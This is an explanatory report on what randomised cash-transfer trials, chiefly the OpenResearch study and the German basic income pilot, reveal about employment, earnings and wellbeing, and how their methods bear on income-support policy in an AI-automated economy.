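# What cash-transfer trials measured, and what to measure before scaling income support in a highly automated economy

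## The trials and the question now put to them

In a cash-transfer trial, researchers arrange for people to receive money without conditions and compare their lives with those of similar people who receive little or nothing. Economists have mostly run these trials to learn about poverty. Governments and AI companies now also cite them as evidence about a future in which machines do much of the work that people now do for wages. A finance ministry preparing for that future would ask whether the existing trials show what large, lasting payments would do if AI permanently removed many jobs.

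Separate research covers the budget side of the question. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), for instance, work through scenarios for how AI could affect US federal debt. The trials provide evidence on how people respond to the money, and the relevance of that evidence depends on whom the researchers paid, how much, for how long, and what they compared the payments with.

Those now proposing such payments want different things. Elon Musk wants "universal high income" in the form of federal cheques, according to a post quoted by Rajan (2026) in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, found that he had said little else about how it would work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to finance the OpenResearch study, a US trial that paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month, but he is now less keen on cash alone. In May 2026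 he argued for giving citizens an ownership stake in AI wealth or a share of computing power, as Knight (2026) reported in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. Two months later, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reported that he had offered 5% of the company to a US sovereign wealth fund, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic stays closer to basic income. According to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, he would tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for one if demand for labour fell permanently, and would add wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood spoke in January 2026 of "some sort of UBI" together with retraining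 for workers in industries that AI shrinks. The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI* noted that this was not government policy, and Britain has since changed prime minister. Google DeepMind's researchers have compared a range of policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, evaluate eleven policies for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 measures and favours a phased strategy built around a negative income tax.

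### What the proposals would pay, and to whom

People often call all of these schemes "basic income", but they differ in ways that affect how much a ministry can learn from each trial. A guaranteed income gives regular, unconditional cash to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, while a universal basic income (UBI) gives it to everyone in a country or area. The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Knight's round-up, adds that each person should receive a UBI individually, with no means test and no duty to work. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, also requires the sum to be large enough to free people from economic insecurity. The OpenResearch study and the German pilot, the two most informative trials for rich countries, both tested a guaranteed income, so their recipients lived among neighbours, employers and landlords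 whose incomes had not changed.

Under a negative income tax, the government tops up the incomes of people who earn little and withdraws the top-up as they earn more. Suppose the full payment is $12,000 a year and the government takes back 50 cents of it for every dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000 on top, and the payment runs out at earnings of $24,000. Below that point, a worker keeps only half of any extra pay. The scheme therefore affects how much people work both by giving them more money and by reducing what they gain from an extra hour.

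The income effect is the change in work that comes from having more money while the reward for an extra hour stays the same. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), which reports the OpenResearch results, points out that earlier US research on negative income taxes and on the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, dealt with programmes that changed both income and the reward for work. The flat $1,000 in the OpenResearch study did not shrink when a recipient earned more, so its effect on work comes close to a pure income effect. That makes the result easier to interpret, but we can't infer directly from it how people would respond to the negative income tax that the Google DeepMind paper recommends.

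A job guarantee is a public offer of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one. It belongs in the comparison because it provides both an income and a workplace, whereas people who receive cash must find for themselves whatever a job used to give them besides pay. Neither of the two main trials compared cash with a job guarantee.

The trial evidence is less relevant to Altman's ownership schemes. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control citizens get over the machines and companies that earn the income. UBI gives them little beyond a vote, a sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, and "universal basic capital" gives them the shares directly. The case for ownership rests on the worry that the state may stop paying people whose labour has lost most of its value. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too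 fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already keeps up large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. A trial with a fixed end date has no bearing on that dispute, because it can only show what people do with money they trust to arrive for a few years.

### How to read a trial result

People who receive a benefit usually differ from people who do not, in health, luck or how hard they looked for help, so simply comparing them cannot separate the effect of the benefit from the effects of those differences. Randomised trials address this by choosing at random who in a pool of eligible people gets the payment. The rest, who get nothing or a token sum, form the control group. If the pool is large enough, the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure.

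The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that random assignment to the payment caused. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

treatment effect = average outcome in the paid group − average outcome in the control group

An average effect can hide individual changes that offset each other. If the number of people working falls by three in every hundred, three people may have stopped working, or ten may have stopped and seven started.

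For outcomes that are shares, such as the share of people with a job, researchers report the effect in percentage points. If 60% of the control group and 57% of the group receiving cash have a job, the effect is a fall of 3 percentage points, or 5% relative to the control group. News reports often swap the two figures.

Wellbeing has no natural unit, and questionnaires score it on different scales, such as 0 to 5 or 1 to 11. Dividing an effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies between people, puts results from different scales in the same unit. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.25 SD is half a point. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move the person in the middle above roughly 60% of the control group.

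Every estimate has a margin of error due to chance, which shrinks as the groups grow. For an outcome in SD units, a rough 95% margin is 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the paid and control groups. The margin is about ±0.08 SD for the OpenResearch study, with 1,000 and 2,000 people, and about ±0.20 SD for the German pilot, with 107 and 1,580. A larger control group would hardly have narrowed the pilot's margin, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from having only 107 people in the paid group.

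Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of false findings. A researcher who tests 56 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three to pass by luck even if the payment did nothing. Both teams registered their trials in advance and corrected for the number of tests. The OpenResearch team grouped related questions into summary indices, and the German team used a procedure that limits the expected share of false findings among those it reports.

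Attrition, the loss of participants from follow-up, can make randomised groups no longer comparable. If unhappy people in the control group stop answering surveys while unhappy people in the paid group carry on out of gratitude, the control group will look happier than it is. The difference in attrition between the groups therefore matters more than the total. One check is called Lee bounds. If 96% of one group respond and 93% of the other, the analyst removes about 3% of respondents from the group with the higher response rate and estimates the effect twice, once without its highest outcomes and once without its lowest. A finding that holds in both estimates is fairly safe.

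### The OpenResearch study

The OpenResearch study recruited 87% of its participants by post, 12% through an app that food-stamp recipients use to check their balance, and about 1% through Facebook and Instagram. The letters invited people to join a cash assistance programme that would pay "$50 or more" a month. The team used a commercial company's data to send about 69% of the letters to people who looked eligible, and sent the rest without targeting to reach people whose records were missing or wrong. Some recipients got up to four reminders, and some got up to $20 for filling in a short questionnaire. Two non-profit organisations handled the payments, one covering ten counties in and around Dallas and the other covering nine in and around Chicago. The counties included both urban and rural ones.

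People who answered the letter were signing up for $50 and a chance of a larger, unspecified sum. The letter's modest wording probably kept the study from filling up with campaigners for basic income or people who already planned to quit their jobs.

Applicants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than 300% of the US federal poverty level. The organisers excluded people in publicly subsidised housing and people on the main federal disability benefits because they might have lost that support. Illinois passed a law to protect most other benefits for participants. In Texas, only energy assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, were protected.

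The study used random selection twice. The first draw chose participants from the eligible applicants, with quotas that guaranteed at least 20% each of Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white participants and at least 30% below the poverty line. Everyone who joined then received $50 a month, some of them for many months, while the team collected baseline data and watched for early dropouts. When all 3,000 had enrolled, in October 2020, a second draw raised 1,000 of them to $1,000 a month and left the other 2,000 on $50. Payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023 and continued whether or not participants answered any questions. The study therefore measured the effect of receiving $1,000 a month rather than $50.

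The households were poor but mostly not destitute. Their income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the payments added about 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job, 57% had children at home, and the average household had three members. Vivalt and colleagues compared the participants with census data on eligible Americans and found the two groups similar, except that participants were slightly more likely to rent, hold a degree and be female.

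The study stands out for the number of ways the team checked the same facts. Employers in both states report each worker's earnings every quarter to the agency that runs unemployment insurance, so these payroll records do not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer questions. They miss some freelance and contract work. They are also less complete than the surveys, because only 87.5% of participants agreed to let the researchers use administrative data, and the team matched only 71% of the consenting participants in Illinois and 73% in Texas.

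Interviewers from the University of Michigan spoke to participants before the payments began, after about 18 months and after about 30 months. They reached 97% of participants at the middle interview and 96% at the last. They held the last interview some months before the final payment so that people's preparations for the end of the payments would not affect their answers. Participants also completed short monthly online surveys between interviews and kept time diaries on a phone app. For the diaries, they entered their activities in a 24-hour calendar on a randomly chosen weekday and weekend day, and were paid $5 per diary. The diaries matter for any argument about a world with less work because they record how people used the hours they no longer worked.

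Interview response rates differed little between the groups, by 1.7 percentage points in the middle interview and 3.2 in the last. In the diaries the gap averaged 6.0 points, so the diary findings should be read with a little more caution. The researchers decided in advance to give the last interview 70% of the weight and the middle one 30%, partly because the first year fell in the pandemic. The study's headline averages therefore mostly describe 2022 and 2023, and a change that came and went in the first year barely affects them. The team also asked participants to allow analysis of their administrative records for 30 years, which may later provide evidence on long-run effects.

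### The German pilot

Mein Grundeinkommen, a German charity funded by private donations, paid for the German pilot and recruited for it through a public appeal. It announced the study with DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, in August 2020, and the announcement said that recipients would get €1,200 a month for three years. By December, 2,048,370 people had registered. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team selected 107 recipients from these volunteers.

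The team kept only German residents aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had a net monthly income between €1,100 and €2,600. The lower limit was slightly below the poverty line, and the payment alone came to roughly a poverty-line income for one person. The team chose people who lived alone because they decide for themselves how to spend the money and have no partner whose survey answers could influence theirs. It excluded people on long-term unemployment benefit because the authorities would have cut that benefit by up to the full amount of the payment.

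The charity then invited 20,000 eligible people to a first survey, and 8,971 of them gave complete answers and consent. A computer sorted these people into 281 blocks of 32 who resembled one another in mental health, wellbeing, gender, finances and political attitudes. The budget covered 53 blocks, so the researchers discarded the poorly matched ones and picked 53 that together reflected the eligible volunteers in gender, education and income. They randomly chose two people in each block to receive the payment, plus a third in one randomly chosen block, for a total of 107 recipients. After a few withdrawals, 1,580 controls remained.

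Each block works as a small trial of its own. The researchers subtract the controls' average from the average of the paid members and then take the mean across the blocks:

treatment effect = (1/53) × Σ (paid average in block − control average in block)

With only 107 recipients, chance could easily have put more anxious or more prosperous people in one group than the other, and the matching reduces that risk. For the wellbeing outcomes, the team also measured each person's change since the first survey, divided by the spread of scores in that survey. The published margin for the main wellbeing index is about ±0.15 SD, narrower than the rough ±0.20 above, as expected from matching and averaging several surveys.

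Payments ran from spring 2021 to spring 2024, were tax-free, and raised recipients' monthly income by between 46% and 110%. In return, recipients only had to complete six half-yearly online surveys of 15 to 20 minutes each. Controls received €10 per survey and a €30 bonus for finishing all six. Two more surveys, 6 and 18 months after the last payment, brought the total to eight follow-ups and covered what happened after the money stopped, which the published OpenResearch interviews do not.

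The surveys covered mood, stress, purpose in life, life satisfaction, money, work and time use. Nearly all of these measures were self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure the stress hormone cortisol in hair samples, but too few participants supplied them. All 107 recipients contributed to the main wellbeing index, as did 1,477 of the 1,580 controls.

Volunteers knew how much money was on offer, so the control group knew what they had missed. Their disappointment could have lowered their answers and made the payment look more effective than it was. Bohmann and colleagues examined this and judged it unlikely to explain the results. The volunteers had also signed up for an experiment on basic income, and about half of each group supported the idea at the outset. Because the two groups held similar views, this does not bias the comparison between them, but it makes it harder to say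 how people who never volunteered would respond.

About 94% of the German participants had paid work when the pilot began, and the average working week was about 37 hours. In the OpenResearch study, 58% had a job. The American payment usually went into a household of three, while the German one went to a person living alone, so the German recipients had far more money per head to use as they liked. Bohmann and colleagues think this difference explains much of the gap between the two trials' wellbeing results. But the trials also differed in country, recruitment method and welfare state, so comparing them cannot by itself show whether this explanation is right.

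### The other trials

Rogelberg reported early in 2026 that the Stanford Basic Income Lab had counted 163 basic income pilots in the United States, 41 of them still active. Far fewer have been large randomised trials with published results on work. Vivalt and colleagues compare their own study with four recent American ones, which differ widely in generosity. A recipient in the OpenResearch trial got $36,000 in all, and one in the German trial got €43,200.

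| Trial | Place | Payment | Period | Total per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's First Years (low-income new mothers) | Four US cities | $333 a month | 72 months, starting between May 2018 and July 2019 | About $24,000 |
| Compton Pledge | Compton, California | $450 a month on average | Two years | About $10,800 |
| Chelsea Eats | Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month | November 2020 to August 2021 | Up to $4,000 |
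| One-time payment trial | United States | $500 or $2,000 | A single payment between July 2020 and May 2021 | $500 or $2,000 |

Mothers in the Baby's First Years comparison group received a token $20 a month, much like the $50 in the OpenResearch study. The control group in the one-time payment trial received nothing.

Economists also study unearned income outside designed experiments, using lottery winnings, casino profits paid to Native American families, and the yearly dividend that Alaska's state-owned Permanent Fund pays residents. People who buy lottery tickets tend to be richer and more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would reach. The Alaska dividend is closest to the universal, lasting payment in the ministry's question, but it was only $1,606 in 2019, less than two months of the OpenResearch payment.

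## Work, hours and earnings

In theory, a regular payment could lead people to work less or more. The usual reason to expect less work is the income effect, in which people with more money tend to choose more of what they value, including time away from a job. But money also pays for things that make work possible, such as childcare or a car repair, and it lets someone without a job turn down a bad offer and wait for a better one. Waiting lowers employment at first but may raise earnings later.

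Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, the employment paper from the German pilot, show the ambiguity with a model of job search. An unemployed person receives job offers at random and accepts one if it leaves them better off than living on the payment, b, and looking further. A higher payment improves both options, so the effect depends on which improves more. In a simplified case where people consider only the present, the least productive job worth taking is:

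lowest acceptable productivity = b^γ − b + constant, with γ between 0 and 1

The first term is the value of the payment to someone with no other income, for whom each extra euro brings a little less benefit than the one before. The second is its value to someone with a job, who can trade part of the wage for better conditions and so gets full value from each extra euro. While b is small, the first term grows faster as b rises, so people become choosier and stay unemployed longer. Once b is large, the second grows faster, and people accept jobs they would have refused with a smaller payment. If γ is one half, the turning point is b = 0.25. The model's units don't correspond to euros, so we can't use it to tell which side of the turning point €1,200 a month is on.

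### Employment and hours in the OpenResearch study

Vivalt and colleagues revised their paper in January 2026, so its figures differ slightly from those in most press coverage, which draws on the 2024 version. The revised paper gives three estimates of the effect on employment.

| Source | Control group with a job | Effect of the payment (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 74% | −2.3 | −4.7 to 0.1 |
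| Payroll records | 61% | −6.6 | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Both, pooled | 63% | −4.1 | −7.4 to −0.8 |

The pooled figure uses payroll records for participants whom the team could match and survey answers for those who did not agree to share their records. The team prefers this figure, and it is the fairest single number to quote, but the gap between the first two rows needs explaining. Payroll records miss much freelance and contract work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into it, but the team looked for such a shift and found little sign of one. Some recipients may also have overstated their employment to interviewers. In a companion paper, the team found that recipients came to value work more than the control group did and to view people without jobs more negatively, which might make it awkward to admit to being out of work.

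The measures of hours are much more consistent. Recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group according to surveys, 1.4 according to phone diaries and 1.5 according to a separate set of time-use questions. The control group averaged about 30 hours, counting people without a job as zero, so the reduction was 4% to 5%. Recipients spent the time mainly on leisure.

Partners cut back as well. Participants and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners accounted for about 1.2 hours of that reduction. Only a third of participants lived with a partner, and the average counts everyone else as zero, so those partners must have cut back by roughly three or four hours on average. This is a rough inference from a noisy estimate. The team had not planned the partner analysis, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number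 of tests.

Most of the drop in employment came from people leaving their main job rather than a second one. Many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, which may explain why more full-time workers didn't ask for shorter weeks instead. At the start of the study, 44% of employed participants said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

The effect grew during the three years but shrank towards the end, when recipients also searched more for jobs. In payroll records from after the payments stopped, recipients' employment and earnings were still somewhat lower than the control group's, but the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

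The reductions were larger among participants who began above the poverty line, were in their twenties, had no degree or lived in Texas. People recruited through the food-stamp app, who were poorer than the rest, did not significantly reduce their work. All of these comparisons are exploratory, but the one by income has the most support because studies of lottery winners show the same pattern.

### How much less people earned

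Economists often summarise such results as the earnings people give up for each extra dollar they receive. Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. Their own income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, and their household's was about $3,200 lower:

individual response = 1,800 / 11,400 ≈ 0.16

household response = 3,200 / 11,400 ≈ 0.28

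A household therefore gave up about 28 cents of income for each extra dollar and was 72 cents better off.

The individual figure combines a $1,600 shortfall in wages, from the pooled payroll and survey data, with about $200 from self-employment, gig work and other sources. The household figure is less certain because it comes from a single question about total household income. Participants' answers implied a shortfall of $4,300. A similar question about their own income had given a shortfall of $2,400, about a third more than the $1,800 the team considers accurate, so the team scaled the household shortfall down in the same proportion. The result also depends on how much of the money people saved. If recipients ended the three years with $5,000 more in net wealth than the control group, which Vivalt and colleagues treat as the optimistic end of the plausible range, the household response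 rises to about 0.33.

Wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly in 2022 and 2023. Recipients' earnings also rose, but by less than the control group's.

The results gave little support to the theory's hopeful predictions. Recipients did not report fewer obstacles to work, such as problems with transport or childcare. Their average spell out of work lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8, and they were more likely to have applied for a job recently but sent fewer applications. The longer search did not lead to better jobs. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations in an index of job quality, which combined 35 questions about pay, benefits, stability, schedules and treatment at work. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and a rise of more than 58 cents is unlikely. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to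 start one, and the businesses were small (one person bought a vending machine for an apartment block).

Before releasing the results, the team asked economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research network, to predict them. The 43 who answered the employment questions predicted hours fairly accurately but expected wages to rise.

### The German pilot

Recipients in the German pilot were about as likely to have a job as the controls. Bernhard and colleagues obtained social security records for 99 of the 107 recipients and 1,278 controls, and found that the share with a job was 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients. The share working full-time fell by 5.1 points and the share working part-time rose by 3.0. In the surveys, recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the controls. The changes in full-time work, part-time work and hours could all be due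 to chance.

As in the American study, the response was weaker towards the end of the payments. Recipients were also slightly more likely to stay with their original employer. They sent about one job application every six months, compared with one and a half in the control group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a basic income frees people to look for a better job. About 3% more of them were in training or education, but this could also be due to chance.

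An average over 99 people can't support Bernhard and colleagues' statement that "Nobody entered unemployment because of the basic income." The margin on their employment estimate is about ±5 percentage points, so the payment could have moved four or five recipients in a hundred out of work without the trial detecting it. An effect of that size would match the pooled American estimate. The two trials' estimates differ by 3.8 points, with a margin of about ±6, so the true effects may well be the same. The hours estimates are nearly identical.

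There are also reasons to expect a real difference. Nearly all the Germans had a job when the pilot began, and part-time work may have been easier to get than it was for low-paid Americans. Recipients who want more free time don't need to quit if they can drop a day a week. Employers' total spending on recipients, including social insurance contributions, fell by €145 a month, or about 12 cents for each euro paid out. That is close to the 16 cents for individuals in the OpenResearch study, although the German figure is again not statistically distinguishable from zero.

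### Tax experiments and lottery winners

The United States first ran large income trials half a century ago. *The negative income tax* (Moffitt, 1981) summarised four experiments, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural North Carolina and Iowa; Seattle and Denver; and Gary, Indiana. All four tested a negative income tax, which gives people money but also lowers the reward for working, so they ought to show a larger reduction in work than a flat payment of the same size would.

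The experiments showed people working less, but the drop was smaller than many economists had expected. In an overview of a conference on the experiments, Munnell reported that Gary Burtless, who had pooled the results, found a much smaller response than most non-experimental studies had implied.

The experiments also lost participants. According to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024), the New Jersey experiment began with 1,216 people and ended with 983, a loss of 19%, and the rural experiment lost 10%.

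*Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) re-examined the data and concluded that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle, a more serious problem because the paid and unpaid groups there were not comparable to begin with. In Denver, and in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, single parents who had been on welfare beforehand worked more under the negative income tax, probably because the old welfare rules rewarded work even less. Earlier analyses had found only reductions among single parents. A payment's effect on work therefore depends on what it replaces, and the OpenResearch payments replaced almost nothing because they were added to existing benefits.

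Lottery wins provide a cleaner measure of the income effect because, apart from tax, they leave the reward for working almost unchanged. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used US tax records to compare people's earnings before and after they won state lottery prizes between 1999 and 2016. For every $100 won, households earned about $2.30 a year less. The drop was $1.30 for the poorest quarter and $3.10 for the richest.

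Comparing a prize with a monthly payment requires deciding how much of the prize counts as income each year. Golosov and colleagues estimate that winners spread the money over the rest of their lives, using 4 or 5 cents of each dollar a year. For every $100 won, winners use roughly $4.60 a year and their household earnings fall by $2.30 a year, or about 50 cents per dollar of yearly income. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) quotes 52 cents from the later published version of the Golosov paper.

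That is nearly double the 28 cents from the OpenResearch study, but the two figures rest on opposite assumptions about saving. The 28-cent figure is calculated as if recipients used all the money as it came in. If they had behaved like the winners in the model, a typical 30-year-old would have put only about $95 of the extra $950 each month, or $1,140 a year, toward spending and time off combined. Their households gave up $3,200 a year in income alone, so they didn't behave that way.

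Older estimates are lower. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s and found a reduction of about 11 cents. Golosov and colleagues get similar results with the same measures, but argue that those measures understate the drop in earnings and overstate the size of the prizes. They also find consistently smaller effects in studies from Sweden and the Netherlands, and warn against applying one country's estimate to another.

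### The dispute over the US city pilots

American cities and charities have run many smaller pilots, and two recent reviews of them reach opposite conclusions. Corinth and Mayhew, at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, found 122 guaranteed income pilots that started between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised and had published employment results. On average, these thirty raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points, but the four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. Corinth and Mayhew put more trust in the larger trials, whose results fit earlier research on income effects, but they advise caution about all of them.

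The other review, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (September 2026), is by the Economic Security Project, which supports guaranteed income and funded early pilots in Jackson, Mississippi, and Stockton, California. It covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings.

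Many of the figures behind that conclusion are before-and-after changes, which can mislead. In Seattle, the share of participants with a job rose from 37% to 66% during the pilot, and in Saint Paul it rose from 49% to 63%. In the OpenResearch study, the share of recipients in work rose from 58% at the start to about 72% in the later surveys. A before-and-after comparison would attribute that 14-point rise to the cash, but the share also rose in the control group, which received $50 a month, from 59% to 74%. Many people enter a pilot at a low point, and these pilots began during or soon after a pandemic that had destroyed millions of jobs.

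The Economic Security Project also cites results with a comparison group, which deserve more weight. In Arlington, Virginia, median monthly income from work rose 36% among recipients and 9% in the control group. Corinth and Mayhew's own table shows employment 12 percentage points higher in Arlington and 11.8 points higher in Rochester, New York. Rochester had 351 recipients and 1,000 controls, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±6 points before accounting for any dropouts, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the result there.

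Studies disagree partly because they define employment differently. In Ithaca, New York, the Economic Security Project reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among recipients, while Corinth and Mayhew find no effect on whether people had a job. Both can be right, because moving from part-time to full-time work does not change whether someone has a job. Baltimore's pilot, which shows a 7-point gain, counted unpaid household work as employment. The Economic Security Project also notes that people who cut their hours often dropped a second or third job, and that single parents in the OpenResearch study were 18% less likely to hold two jobs. Across all participants in that study, however, Vivalt and colleagues attribute the reduction in hours mostly to people leaving their main job.

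Attrition is a bigger problem. The pilots that reported it lost 37% of their participants on average, compared with 3% to 4% in the OpenResearch interviews. Suppose a pilot pays 150 people, half of whom have a job, and the money has no effect on work. At the end, researchers reach 55 of the 75 people with jobs and 40 of the 75 without. They have lost 37% of the group, and 58% of the people they reach have a job. If people with and without jobs drop out of the control group at the same rate, the pilot will report a false employment gain of 8 percentage points. The bias could just as easily run the other way, and a pilot that uses only surveys has no good way to tell.

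Most of the pilots were also too small to detect a plausible effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance of finding, by convention an 80% chance at the 5% significance threshold. For an outcome such as having a job, it is approximately:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the share of people with a job, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the paid and control groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The median pilot in Corinth and Mayhew's review had 151 recipients and the median control group had 175. If 58% of people have a job, as at the start of the OpenResearch study:

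2.8 × √( 0.58 × 0.42 × (1/151 + 1/175) ) ≈ 0.15

Such a pilot can reliably detect only changes of about 15 percentage points or more, nearly four times the pooled OpenResearch estimate. If 37% of each group drops out, this minimum rises to 19 points. An estimated effect must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant, so significant results will tend to be exaggerated. Of the thirty trials, 13 show a rise in employment, 15 a fall and two no change. That is about what one would expect if the true effects were small and most of the measured differences were due to chance.

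Noise alone would rarely produce the gap between the small and large trials, however. The 26 smaller trials in Corinth and Mayhew's table average a gain of about 1.4 points, while the four large ones average a loss of 3.2, and noise should largely cancel out in an average of many trials. Attrition and loose definitions may have pushed up the smaller trials' results. Some of these trials may also have had real benefits, since many enrolled people with particular obstacles to work, such as homelessness or a criminal record. The published results aren't enough to separate these explanations.

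The four large trials have weaknesses too. The table gives the minimum detectable effect for each, assuming that 58% of participants had a job and nobody dropped out.

| Trial | Paid group | Control group | Estimated effect (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | 4,992 | −4 | 3.1 |
| Chelsea Eats | 1,067 | 730 | +0.2 | 6.6 |
| OpenResearch study | 1,000 | 2,000 | −4.1 | 5.4 |
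| Compton Pledge | 695 | 1,402 | −5 | 6.4 |

BIG:LEAP paid its recipients $1,000 a month for a year and was the only one of the four trials large enough to detect a 4-point change reliably, but it lost 55% of its participants. Vivalt and colleagues adjusted for participants' circumstances at the start, which lowered their minimum detectable effect to just under 5 points. Their estimate is the most credible of the four because they kept nearly all their participants and could check participants' answers against employers' records. A new trial with two equal groups and no such adjustment would need about 2,400 people in each group still responding at the end to detect a 4-point change.

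## Stress, mood and life satisfaction

Recipients in the OpenResearch study had more money and slightly more free time, but they felt better for only about a year. Recipients in the German pilot felt better throughout the three years, and still did 18 months after the last payment. The effect a ministry should expect from a lasting scheme depends on why these results differ.

### What the questionnaires measure

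"Wellbeing" includes day-to-day feeling, life satisfaction, mental health and a sense of purpose, which can change independently. Day-to-day feeling is how often someone is cheerful, worried or sad. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, and the parent of a newborn may be tired and irritable most days and still rate it highly. Mental health, in these trials, mostly means symptoms such as hopelessness or constant worry, which can stop people from functioning and which a doctor might treat.

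| Instrument | What it covers | Typical item | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 index | Positive mood in the past two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | German pilot |
| Perceived Stress Scale | Strain and loss of control in the past month | How often have you felt nervous and stressed? | Both |
| Life satisfaction question | Judgement of life as a whole | How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered? | Both |
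| Scale of Positive and Negative Experience | Balance of good and bad feelings | How often have you felt happy? How often sad? | OpenResearch study |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | How often have you had little interest or pleasure in doing things? | OpenResearch study |
| Kessler 6 | General mental distress | How often did you feel hopeless? | OpenResearch study |

Participants answer the WHO-5 on a scale from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and researchers add up the five answers. The WHO-5 measures mood, but doctors also use it to screen for depression because a low total is a good sign of it. The German team combined the WHO-5 with five of the ten stress questions and called the result mental health. The American team's mental health index was broader. It covered stress, depression, distress, anxiety, the number of recent days in good mental health, and whether emotional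 problems had interfered with daily life.

The instruments therefore differ, but the Perceived Stress Scale appears in both trials, and the results differ just as much there.

### Two different results

The table gives the gains relative to each trial's control group. The German figures are averages over the three years of payments.

| Outcome | OpenResearch study | German pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Almost 0.1 SD better in year one, no gain afterwards | 0.295 SD better |
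| Mental health, all measures | Gains above 0.03 SD ruled out over the whole period | 0.306 SD better |
| Life satisfaction | Better in year one, then back to the control group's level | 0.426 SD better |

In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that by the third year of the American trial, recipients' average stress was slightly worse than the control group's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Vivalt and colleagues found the same pattern in life satisfaction and in the balance of good and bad feelings.

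A gain of 0.03 SD is tiny: it would move the median person in the control group past about 1% of the group, compared with 12% for a gain of 0.306 SD. But the 0.03 SD estimate reflects little of the first year, when the gains occurred, because the team gave later answers most of the weight. Even for questions that also appeared in the monthly online surveys, the first year counts for only 6%, so a gain of 0.1 SD in that year would raise the pooled estimate by 0.006 SD.

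In the control group, people with higher incomes reported clearly better mental health. Miller and colleagues also calculated how much $11,400 a year would have improved mental health if income caused all of that difference. Every mental health measure would have improved by more than the trial's margins of error allow. Much of the link between income and mental health must therefore come from something else, such as poor mental health reducing earnings, or from income that people have had for much longer than three years.

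In the German pilot, the gains were about the same size during and after the payments. Bohmann and colleagues combined mental health, life satisfaction and purpose in life into one index, which was 0.379 SD higher during the payments, 0.331 SD higher six months after they ended and 0.362 SD higher after 18 months. The two later gains average 91% of the gain during the payments, but each estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.2 SD, so the true share could be far lower.

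The size of the German effect also depends on how it is calculated. The recipients happened to start out slightly worse off than the controls, and the headline figures compare how much each group changed since the first survey. A group that starts low by chance tends to recover somewhat without help, so this method can overstate the effect. Comparing the groups' scores directly, without adjusting for the starting gap, gives 0.237 SD for mental health and 0.335 SD for life satisfaction. The true effects probably lie between the two sets of figures, and both sets show large effects.

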